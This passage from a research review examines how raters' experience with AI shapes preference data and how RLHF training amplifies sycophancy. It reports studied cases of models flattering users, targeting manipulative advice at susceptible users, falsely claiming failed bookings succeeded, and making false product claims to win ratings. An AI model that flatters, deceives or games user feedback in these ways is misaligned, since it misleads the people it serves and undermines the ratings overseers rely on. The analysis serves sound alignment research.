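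When people voted for one of two responses in 2024, they still picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Rising expectations should produce this pattern, because they lower ratings of both responses equally.

The study is about the overall quality of responses, though, and flattery can't be measured from the log because it contains no text. The voters may have come to expect better answers but not more praise. Chen and colleagues also can't tell whether people raised their standards or became better at noticing faults.

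The tastes of Chatbot Arena's voters can influence a model's training even if its developer never uses their votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers whose models appear on the site can collect the prompts that visitors send to those models. It also reports that training a model on data from the site improved its results on a benchmark that closely tracks the site's rankings. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have a reason to train their models to suit the kind of person who votes there.

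### Research panels

Researchers who recruit a panel can limit how much each person contributes and ask about their experience with AI. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries for the PRISM dataset. They asked each person to hold six conversations with AI models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The 1,396 people who went on to hold conversations supplied 68,371 ratings, about 49 each, and no small group dominated the dataset.

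PRISM also records how familiar people were with AI language models and how often they used them. Before the conversations, 28% of participants called themselves very familiar with the models, 61% somewhat familiar and 10% not familiar at all, and 7% reported using them every day. These questions don't measure how long someone had used AI, but a researcher could still grade the model responses in PRISM for flattery and test whether frequent users rated it differently from people who had rarely or never used a language model.

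A panel's record of newcomers' preferences quickly goes out of date. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025. In 2023, 5.3% of this group used AI language models daily and 19.4% had never used one. Two years later, 32.3% used them daily and only 2.1% had never used one. Three quarters had increased their use, and 4% had reduced it.

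Their stated wishes changed much less. When shown the description of a good AI model they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But few people would write that they want flattery, so their ratings of it could have changed even if their descriptions stayed the same.

In the new experiment, participants talked to four anonymous models side by side, and another AI model scored the responses for sycophancy from 1 to 10. Each point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale, after the researchers accounted for length and several other features of the responses. The participants therefore still tended to reward sycophancy, though nearly a third of them used AI daily. This average doesn't show whether daily users rewarded it more or less than the others, and the 530 who returned may have been more interested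 in AI than those who did not.

Prolific runs a larger panel called HUMAINE. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared pairs drawn from 28 models. Each comparison produced five judgments, including ones on communication style, trust and the overall winner. The 119,890 judgments work out to slightly more than one comparison per person on average, whereas each of the main contributors to Anthropic's early data made thousands.

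Petrova and colleagues recruited separate samples by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but not by AI experience. Age made the most difference to how models ranked. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Younger people may also use AI more, in which case some of the difference between age groups could be due to experience. Researchers would have to ask participants about their AI use to find out.

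### Practised raters in first encounters

"Experienced rater" can mean someone who has rated many responses, used AI assistants for years, or used one particular assistant for a long time. Suppose Nadia, a full-time annotator, has compared 20,000 pairs of responses, but the models were unnamed and she used each for only a few turns. Tom has never rated a response, but he has used the same assistant every evening for two years. A company that measured experience by completed tasks would count Nadia as the expert and Tom as a beginner, even though Tom knows far more about what it is like to be praised by the same assistant every day.

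Most of the documented data come from encounters like Nadia's.

| Source | Judgments per person | Contact with one assistant | Raters' AI experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data, Bai and colleagues | About 4,600 comparisons each for the main contributors | Short conversations, but with successive versions of related models | Not in the published demographic comparison |
| Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues | About 70 votes each for the most active 1%, about 2.5 for others | Usually a single exchange | Not recorded |
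| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | About 49 ratings | Conversations of 3.4 turns on average | Familiarity and frequency recorded |
| HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues | About one comparison | Typically six turns, in a session of about 15 minutes | Not used to select participants |
| Buttons inside products | Not public | Anything from one exchange to years of use | Companies may know it from account records |

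On Chatbot Arena, 86% of the votes on unchanging models followed a single exchange. Frequent voters there gain practice comparing responses, but the site keeps giving them new pairs of anonymous models. HUMAINE also gives returning participants new pairs, to prevent learning effects. This makes sense for ranking models fairly, but it also prevents participants from using one assistant long enough that their response to its flattery might change.

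Some effects of experience could carry over from one assistant to another. If many assistants open with "Great question!", an annotator could tire of the phrase, or learn to recognise it, without spending long with any of them. But learning that a particular assistant praises everything requires repeated contact with that assistant. In the experiments on praise from adults, children responded more normally to a stranger even after another adult had praised them many times. An annotator using an anonymous model for the first time may likewise give its compliments the benefit of the doubt.

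Expectations are harder to predict because annotators may also use AI assistants outside work. Someone who uses a warm assistant every evening may find a reserved, anonymous model cold at work. Even raters who have never talked to a particular model may therefore judge it by the standards of another company's product.

People's first ratings of a warm assistant could overstate how much they will like it later. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, the warm models lost more than half of their initial advantage in engagingness. If ratings of flattery changed in the same way, a panel that tried each model once would record the large early advantage, while most daily use would happen after it had shrunk.

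Anthropic's early workers are a partial exception, because they stayed with the project while the company improved its models. In the final phase of about five weeks, the models changed roughly every week. When the workers compared several of the company's models, the scores differed less than in an earlier test. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text. They also suggest, but did not test, that the workers' expectations might have changed after they had spent most of their time with better models.

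Feedback buttons inside products are the only source in the table that regularly collects ratings from people who have used the same assistant for months, but outsiders know least about these raters. PRISM has the best record of its raters' experience with AI, but its conversations were brief. So neither source alone lets researchers compare new and long-term users of one assistant.

### What companies do not disclose

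Cooper and Zafiroglu could not compare their respondents with the wider group of people who rate ChatGPT's responses, because OpenAI does not publish the number or characteristics of those people. When OpenAI explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it said it had added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings, but did not say how many people gave those ratings, how many each person gave, or how long they had used ChatGPT.

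Outsiders would also need to know what happened to the ratings before training. A company might use every vote, limit the number it takes from each user, or remove ratings from people who always press the same button. With a limit of one vote per person, the habitual users in the earlier example would supply 20% of the votes instead of 71%, if every newcomer also voted. For paid annotators, the missing facts include how often they use AI in their own time and how long they work with the same model.

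Companies can probably answer some of these questions from their own records, such as the date someone opened an account. But Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, according to *Who's in Charge?*, and if it deletes a user's unrated conversations first, researchers may no longer be able to tell how much praise that person had read before giving a rating. Storing the account's age and the number of earlier sessions with each rating would preserve part of this history without keeping the conversations.

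## What mixed ratings teach a reward model

A standard reward model has no information about who each rater was, so if newcomers and habitual users choose differently, it has to fit both groups' choices with a single score for each response.

### One score for two groups

Suppose newcomers choose the flattering response to the haiku over the frank one 60% of the time, while habitual users, who have partly tired of praise, choose it 52% of the time. These percentages are invented to illustrate the calculation. As in the earlier example, 20% of users are habitual but supply 71% of the votes.

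In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in score that fits the recorded choices is the log-odds of p, the share of choices that went to flattery:

reward gap = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If the company counts each person once, p is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.584, and the gap is 0.34. If it counts every vote, p is 0.29 × 0.60 + 0.71 × 0.52 = 0.543, and the gap is 0.17. The first gap is twice the second, even though people's preferences are the same in both calculations.

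Now suppose habitual users have come to expect flattery and choose it 68% of the time. Vote counting then gives a gap of 0.65.

| Habitual users choose flattery | The company counts | Share of choices for flattery | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | Each person once | 58.4% | 0.34 |
| 52% of the time | Every vote | 54.3% | 0.17 |
| 68% of the time | Every vote | 65.7% | 0.65 |

The gap is positive in all three cases, so optimisation still favours flattery. Under vote counting, the gap would reverse only if habitual users chose the flattering response less than 46% of the time. If each person counted once, they would have to choose it less than 10% of the time, because newcomers would outnumber them four to one.

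The score also doesn't show how much people disagree. A gap of 0.34 would fit whether everyone chose flattery 58.4% of the time or 58.4% of people always chose it and the rest never did.

### Hidden differences and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's experience with AI is one example. The paper proves that a standard reward model ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins on average against the others.

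With only two responses, this is the same as majority rule, but a third response can change the result. Suppose raters also see a neutral reply that thanks the user for the haiku without judging it. Of every 100 votes on each pair, 52 come from habitual users, who like the frank response best, then the praise, then the neutral reply. The other 48 come from newcomers, who like the praise best, then the neutral reply, then the frank response.

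| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 48% against frank, 100% against neutral | 74% |
| Frank | 52% against praise, 52% against neutral | 52% |
| Neutral | 48% against frank, 0% against praise | 24% |

The reward model ranks praise first, although a majority of raters prefer the frank response to either alternative. Praise has a high average because raters always prefer it to the neutral reply. If a company had compared only praise and frankness, its reward model would have ranked frankness higher.

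Raters who understood this could exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the habitual users pretended to prefer the neutral reply to the praise, the average for praise would fall to 48% and the frank reply would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can give raters an incentive to do this.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score, and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. Real preference data meet none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work on voting and machine learning, also points out that the candidates in an election are fixed, whereas a language model can write a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect more data.

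Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

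Flattery could divide users in a similar way. If 80 newcomers each gain 1 point of satisfaction from a flattering response and 20 habitual users each lose 6, flattery lowers average satisfaction by 0.4 points but still gets 80% of the votes when each person votes once. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

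A reward model can still rank responses by their average value if hidden differences between raters act like random noise that is independent and equally large for every response. But if experience changed how people react to flattery and not how they react to frankness, raters would disagree more about flattering responses, so the noise would not be equally large.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They used Anthropic's early data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but did not include which instruction applied in the models' input. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Using the low end of the estimated range as the score reduced this to 13%, while accuracy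 at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

The same method might penalise flattery that divides raters, but it would also penalise frank responses if raters disagreed about them as much. Nobody has tried it on raters who differ in their experience with AI.

### How training enlarges a small gap

A gap of 0.17 may sound negligible, since it means that raters chose flattery only 54% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a small gap into a large change in behaviour. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference data.) Their analysis depends on optimisation pressure, β, which sets how strongly training pushes a model towards high-scoring responses and away from its starting behaviour. For two responses, their formula becomes

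odds of flattery after training = odds before training × exp(β × reward gap).

The table applies it to a model that flatters half the time before training.

| Reward gap | Flattery after training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 54% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.34 | 58% | 85% | 97% |
| 0.65 | 66% | 96% | Nearly 100% |

At β = 1, the model flatters as often as raters chose flattery, and at higher β it flatters much more often. Counting votes instead of people halved the gap in the first scenario, but doubling β cancels that benefit.

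The result also depends on how often the model flatters to begin with. With a gap of 0.34 and β = 5, a model that starts by flattering in 1% of its responses would reach about 5%, not 85%.

Real models choose among far more than two responses. Shapira and colleagues show that, in general, training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs when agreement is especially common among the high-scoring responses the model already produces. When training pushes only lightly toward higher scores, comparing the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses is enough to predict whether agreement will increase.

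Under heavy pressure, a few very high scores can make flattery more common even when frank responses score higher on average. Suppose all frank responses score 0, while 99% of flattering ones score −0.1 and the other 1% score 2. Flattery scores lower on average, and at β = 1 its share of responses drops slightly, from 50% to 49%. At β = 5 its share rises to more than 99%, and nearly all of those flattering responses are the kind that scores 2.

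Shapira and colleagues relate a reward model's scores to raters' choices. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they calculate the log-odds that raters choose agreement, then average the results. If this average is positive, the reward model gives agreement a higher average score. Agreement can win most of the votes even when the average is negative. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the correction is outstanding. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so light training would reduce agreement.

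This result assumes that people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, and choices pooled from newcomers and habitual users usually don't fit it exactly. Shapira and colleagues therefore calculate how much error the result can tolerate. If all the choice probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the reward model misses them by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap can be at most 0.125 smaller than the bias. A bias of 0.17 would then still produce a positive gap, but it might not if the average error were 3 points.

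Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling made the model agree with the user more often as N grew. On the rest, where the corrections scored higher, the model agreed less often as N grew.

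The experiment supports the predicted direction of change, but it tested factual agreement rather than praise. These reward models preferred the correction in most cases. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and no company has either.

Han and colleagues found that users of Meta's live chatbot were twice as likely to give a heart to a message containing "bye" as to the average message. After the stronger round of training on hearts, the share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

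Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to keep training from making such agreement more common. In the two-response example, the penalty for flattery would equal the reward gap. A company that estimated the gap from newcomers' choices alone would set the penalty at 0.41, which is too small if the real gap is 0.65. The company would also need a reliable way to detect flattery, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

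Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate responses to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief is likely to prefer agreement. They did not test this, but if they are right, ratings from ordinary users would be riskier training data than ratings from annotators who read someone else's conversation.

### When a model can tell users apart

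So far, the model has treated newcomers and habitual users alike. But an assistant can often learn something about a user from the conversation or its memory, so training can teach it to treat people differently.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with simulated users. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. A short background description gave the chatbot clues about which kind of user it was talking to. The researchers repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trained the chatbot on them.

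Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the users' descriptions did not call the susceptible ones gullible. A single score that did not depend on the descriptions could not have produced this result, because 98% of users preferred the sensible response.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings but had side effects in others. In a separate experiment, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed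 bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of booking instead.

Flattery could produce a milder version of this effect. If newcomers choose it 60% of the time and habitual users 52%, a model that can tell the groups apart faces reward gaps of 0.41 and 0.08. At β = 5, starting from an even split, it would flatter newcomers 88% of the time and habitual users 60%. If habitual users instead choose flattery 68% of the time, they would get more of it than newcomers. The model could tell the groups apart from the memory profiles that made some models more sycophantic in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

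Williams and colleagues used language models to play the users and decided in advance which users would reward harmful advice. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward it, or whether they would be new or habitual users. It also assumes that the model's input contains some clue to how a user will rate it. A model is usually less able to target paid annotators because it has no information about them, unless they hold their own conversations with it, as Anthropic's early workers did.

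### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The blogger Simon Willison quoted a Reddit user's report that the model had called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "absolutely brilliant". By Sunday the company had judged the model's behaviour unacceptable and changed its system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

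The update added a reward signal from thumbs ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's account doesn't describe a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

Like the training signal, the user tests before release relied on measures that can reward flattery: thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of responses, and usage. If 54% of users choose a more flattering model, it will look like a clear improvement after about 1,000 comparisons. The company's automated tests also generally looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy.

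Some expert testers worried more about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good.

OpenAI did not say whether the users in the test were new or habitual, or whether the two groups rated the update differently. The complaints after release don't provide this information, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users and even a small minority could produce many complaints. Habitual users may have found the sudden increase in praise especially obvious. But many habitual users also protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o a few months later, so evidently not all of them had come to dislike its style.

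### Thumbs ratings of Claude

Ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also suggest that people can approve of responses that may not be good for them. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It used an AI classifier to look for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, moral judgments that were not really their own, or decisions that went against their values. In some cases, Claude had confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it had written every message in a romantic relationship for the user to send.

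Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. This pattern held across topics.

When conversations contained signs that harm had already happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They fell well below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values. These users often said they regretted it, and one wrote that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because those users did not know they were wrong.

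Disempowerment is much broader than flattery, although the two overlap. Anthropic says sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting users' beliefs. In later Anthropic figures quoted by Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

The ratings have other limits besides the self-selection of raters. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have pressed thumbs-up for a useful answer several messages before the worrying one. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful response. The classifier also makes mistakes, and the analysis did not separate new users from habitual ones.

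The mix of raters may also have changed. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, and the researchers could not tell why. Users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems as they got used to Claude. Or people may have had fewer reasons to rate ordinary conversations as the model made fewer basic errors. In either case, a reward model trained on ratings from late 2025 would learn from different situations than one trained on ratings from a year earlier.

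A reward model does not necessarily favour the responses that users rate highly. The same researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, to select among them. Selecting from more candidates did not much change how often the chosen response was disempowering. Other training goals had apparently offset the preference seen in the thumbs ratings, but not enough to make the reward model disfavour such responses.

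### Why first-session ratings can mislead

Many preference ratings, like those from Cheng and colleagues' eight-turn live chat, come from people who have just started using a model and still find its praise new.

Kirk and colleagues conclude from their four-week trial that short-term preferences like those used in training overestimate people's lasting approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The warm chatbots' advantage in engagingness fell from 11 points to 4 over the month and averaged 7.4, so first-session ratings alone would have overestimated the average by about half. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable, so using only the first session would not have caused this error.

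Users also give first-session ratings before they see the consequences. The haiku's author may give the praise a thumbs-up today and receive a rejection from a magazine next month. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw simulated outcomes of an AI consultant's advice before giving feedback. Models trained on this feedback gave more useful advice than models trained on immediate reactions, and users remained highly satisfied. The method corrects for bad outcomes, but it would not necessarily reveal that people had tired of praise.

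Early reactions still partly predict later behaviour. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that each 10-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of continued use, a slightly stronger link than for thumbs-up ratings. But people who already planned to use the chatbot a lot may also have given hearts more often.

First-session data could even underestimate how often habitual users will choose flattery. In the earlier example of rising expectations, the habitual user no longer enjoyed flattery but disliked frankness so much that they preferred flattery twice as strongly as the newcomer did.

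## Choosing and weighting raters

A company can adjust for its raters' experience with AI only if it has recorded that experience. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the datasets open to researchers usually don't record what raters had read before a judgment or how long they had been working, and don't always identify raters reliably. Companies also publish little about how they hire raters. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models mentions diversity of age, gender presentation, race and ethnicity for some data collection, but doesn't explain how the company screened or trained its annotators.

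### Weighting votes by experience

In the earlier example, habitual users made up 20% of users but cast 200 of every 280 votes, or 71%. To make the votes match the population, the company can divide each group's share of users by its share of votes:

habitual user's vote: 0.20/0.714 = 0.28

newcomer's vote: 0.80/0.286 = 2.8

During training, each vote then counts in proportion to its weight, which changes whose preferences the data represent. In the earlier scenario where habitual users have partly tired of praise, weighting raises the overall share of votes for flattery from 54.3% to 58.4%. In the scenario where they have come to expect praise, weighting lowers the share from 65.7% to 61.6%.

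Unequal weights also make the result less precise, because it depends heavily on a small number of votes. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted votes that would give the same precision:

effective votes = (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights).

Of 1,000 votes, about 714 have a weight of 0.28 and 286 a weight of 2.8. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,296, so the effective number of votes is 1,000,000/2,296, or about 435. Weighting therefore raises the standard error of the share of votes for flattery from about 1.6 percentage points to 2.4.

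This calculation treats every vote as independent, but ten votes from one person tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case where each person always votes the same way, the 1,000 unweighted votes are equivalent to only about 135 independent ones, because 71 habitual users cast most of them. The weighted votes are equivalent to 357, one for each person. In this example, weighting no longer reduces precision once the correlation between one person's votes reaches about 0.22.

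The company could avoid large weights by inviting newcomers and habitual users in the right proportions, which survey researchers call stratified sampling. It would keep the full value of its 1,000 votes if each came from a different person, but it would have to find 800 newcomers willing to vote.

Weighting makes little difference when frequent raters give similar judgments to other raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared averages that counted every pair of responses equally with averages that counted every annotator equally. The two averages differed by less than one point in each category. That analysis did not concern flattery, but a company could run the same check before deciding whether to weight its data.

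The choice of target population is also a question of fairness that statistics can't settle. Counting each user once gives newcomers 80% of the influence. Habitual users could object that they read most of the responses and so receive most of the flattery. Counting each response read would bring the weights back towards the original vote shares.

An alternative is to model the groups separately and combine them later. Gordon and colleagues introduced "jury learning" (also discussed by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk), in which a model keeps dissenting raters' perspectives instead of merging them into one majority label. A company could use this to predict how newcomers and habitual users would each vote, then choose a jury with any mix of the two. It could compare an 80/20 jury with a 50/50 one without collecting more votes, but it would still need enough votes from both groups to predict well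 how each would vote.

Neither weights nor juries remove an influence that all raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with stress among annotators, and they propose, but have not shown, that it shifts what they reward. The same reasoning applies to praise. If every rater has spent a year with similarly warm assistants, recruiting more of them will not reveal how people without that experience would vote. Shared influences also reduce precision. For n raters whose judgments have a correlation of ρ with one another, the effective number is

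n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 raters and a correlation of only 0.01, this is about 91.

A company may also need to weight by the content of conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters, but also suggest balancing the data by how valid users' claims are, how open users are to disagreement, and the subject. Different datasets need different corrections. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for validating responses rose from 7.8 percentage points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 when a lot was. In Anthropic's early data, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 when more was at stake. The datasets differ in their instructions and prompts as well as their raters, so these figures don't show what changing the raters alone would do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train a model on rebalanced data.

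### Ratings after weeks of use

Ratings can improve if people judge a response again once they know how it turned out, or if they judge new responses once the assistant is no longer a novelty.

The human experiment in *RLHS* shows how much outcomes can affect ratings. Two hundred people shopped for products with a chatbot. Some used a model trained on immediate feedback, and others used one trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes. Right after the conversation, people rated the two models almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. The first model's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first model and 23% for the second.

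Adding more raters would not have revealed this difference if they had all rated immediately. But the first model had learned to make false claims about products, and buyers soon discover that such claims are false. Praise for a haiku is harder to check, so a delayed rating would help most when the flattery leads to a decision, such as sending the poem to a magazine.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings in everyday life. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on subjects such as travel, shopping and homework. When they later opened an email that closely matched an earlier conversation, such as a booking confirmation, the extension prompted them to rate that conversation again.

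Eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 conversations, lowering it for 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned that it no longer applied. Trust was the only measure to change significantly (p = 0.045), and the sample is tiny. All the participants had used AI for at least a year and used it at least several times a week, so even habitual users can reconsider their first ratings.

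To learn whether the appeal of flattery lasts, a company would need people to rate fresh responses at, say, their first and twentieth sessions, as in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. At the £12 an hour that this trial paid, twenty ten-minute sessions cost £40 per person. The delay may be a bigger problem than the expense, because a company that updates its model every few weeks could replace the model before the later ratings arrive.

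Late ratings also come only from people who haven't quit. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), a study of review prompts on a games platform, predicts the same problem for feedback prompts on AI assistants, but has no evidence from assistants. A company could contact a random sample of everyone who started using its assistant, including people who quit. If the people who quit don't reply, it could use their first ratings to weight the people who stayed.

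In the earlier example of 100 newcomers, 54 of the 60 who liked flattery and 20 of the 40 who disliked it remained after several months. Their chances of staying were 0.9 and 0.5, so the company weights each remaining person in the first group by 1/0.9 = 1.11 and each in the second by 1/0.5 = 2. The 54 then count as 60 and the 20 as 40, which restores the original average premium of 0.2. This weighting works only if people who quit would have developed the same tastes as similar people who stayed.

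Surveying the same people repeatedly can also change their answers, an effect survey researchers call "panel conditioning". One of Gebreegziabher's participants said the repeated surveys had made them more conscious of the assistant's tendency to be overly affirming, and they became more critical of supportive responses. If this person's ratings of flattery fell, a company might wrongly conclude that ordinary use had changed their taste.

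To measure panel conditioning, the company could ask some users every week and others, chosen at random, only once after eight weeks. If both groups had used the same assistant and similar people replied in each, any difference at week eight would come from the repeated questions. The company could instead estimate satisfaction without asking users anything. *Reading Between the Lines*, the study of a programmers' assistant described earlier, could do this from the tone of users' next messages in about 67% of conversations, compared with 2% that had thumbs ratings. But tone can't show whether a user was pleased with the code or with the compliment that came before it.

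### Pairs that differ only in flattery

In ordinary preference data, the flattering response may also be longer, clearer or more accurate than the frank one. To measure how much raters prefer flattery itself, a company can include pairs of responses that differ mainly in how flattering they are.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for sycophancy. They began with 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote an ordinary response to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote that version to remove the sycophancy. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any quirks of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair.

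The majority chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An even split could also mean that some raters usually choose sycophancy and others usually reject it. Grouping the raters by their experience with AI would show whether newcomers and habitual users differ in this way.

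The company would need to check that its pairs differ in flattery but not in agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants and a language model rated 160 conversations for flattery and agreement on separate nine-point scales. The model's ratings matched the assistants' at least as closely as the assistants' ratings matched each other, so automated checks seem feasible.

Developers already plant test items to find careless raters. For *Play Favorites* (2025), researchers altered responses so that they clearly deserved a low score on some measure, and removed annotators who repeatedly failed to notice. On average, the remaining annotators agreed with a more expert team on 91% of judgments. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models annotators as either committed or choosing at random, and uses questions with known answers to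 monitor them.

A preference for flattery can't be checked against a correct answer. A rater who always picks the warmer of two equally accurate responses may be paying close attention and just enjoy warmth. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers have to choose whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses, and that they often don't state their reasons for such choices. The reason matters here because the case for removal depends on the raters' job. If raters are supposed to represent users, removing the ones who like praise misrepresents what users prefer. A company has better grounds for excluding raters who are swayed by compliments if their job is to judge the quality of poems.

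A company can also remove these people by accident. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that questions with known answers don't suit votes inside a product, where users write their own prompts. They propose showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

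1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.7, a fully attentive user (η = 1) chooses the stronger model 70% of the time and a careless one (η = 0) 50% of the time. The company estimates η from each user's votes and discards the votes of users who seem careless. If the weaker model flatters more, an attentive user who enjoys flattery might choose each model half the time, and the method would class that user as careless. If the stronger model flatters more, the method will instead favour users who like flattery.

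The method also favours people who vote often. Suppose a company assumes at first that half its users are attentive and half are careless. A user who has voted once, for the stronger model, then has a 58% probability of being attentive, while a user who has chosen the stronger model in 35 of 50 votes has a 98% probability. If the company kept only users it was at least 90% sure were attentive, it would discard every newcomer who had voted only once.

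A company can use planted pairs to measure raters' taste for flattery and adjust for it without removing anyone. Suppose a group chooses the flattering version 60% of the time when nothing else differs. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, which is the group's flattery premium on the reward model's scale. If the same group then splits evenly between a flattering response and a frank one that differ in other ways too, the log-odds are 0, and subtracting the premium leaves −0.41 for the flattering response. Without the flattery, the frank response would have won about 60% of the votes. The company can then decide separately how much weight to give people's enjoyment of praise.

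Estimating one person's rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take nearly 100 planted pairs, so in practice a company would estimate it for groups. The adjustment also assumes that flattery adds the same amount in every conversation, so it could fail if people like praise for their poems but not for their tax questions. Raters who see many planted pairs may also work out what the test is about, which is another form of panel conditioning.

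### Separate questions about accuracy, usefulness and pleasantness

When raters answer a single question about which response is better, each decides how much a compliment should count. Asking separate questions makes that decision visible. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe a basic version of this in ChatGPT's 2023 feedback window, which included checkboxes based on whether a response was helpful, honest and harmless.

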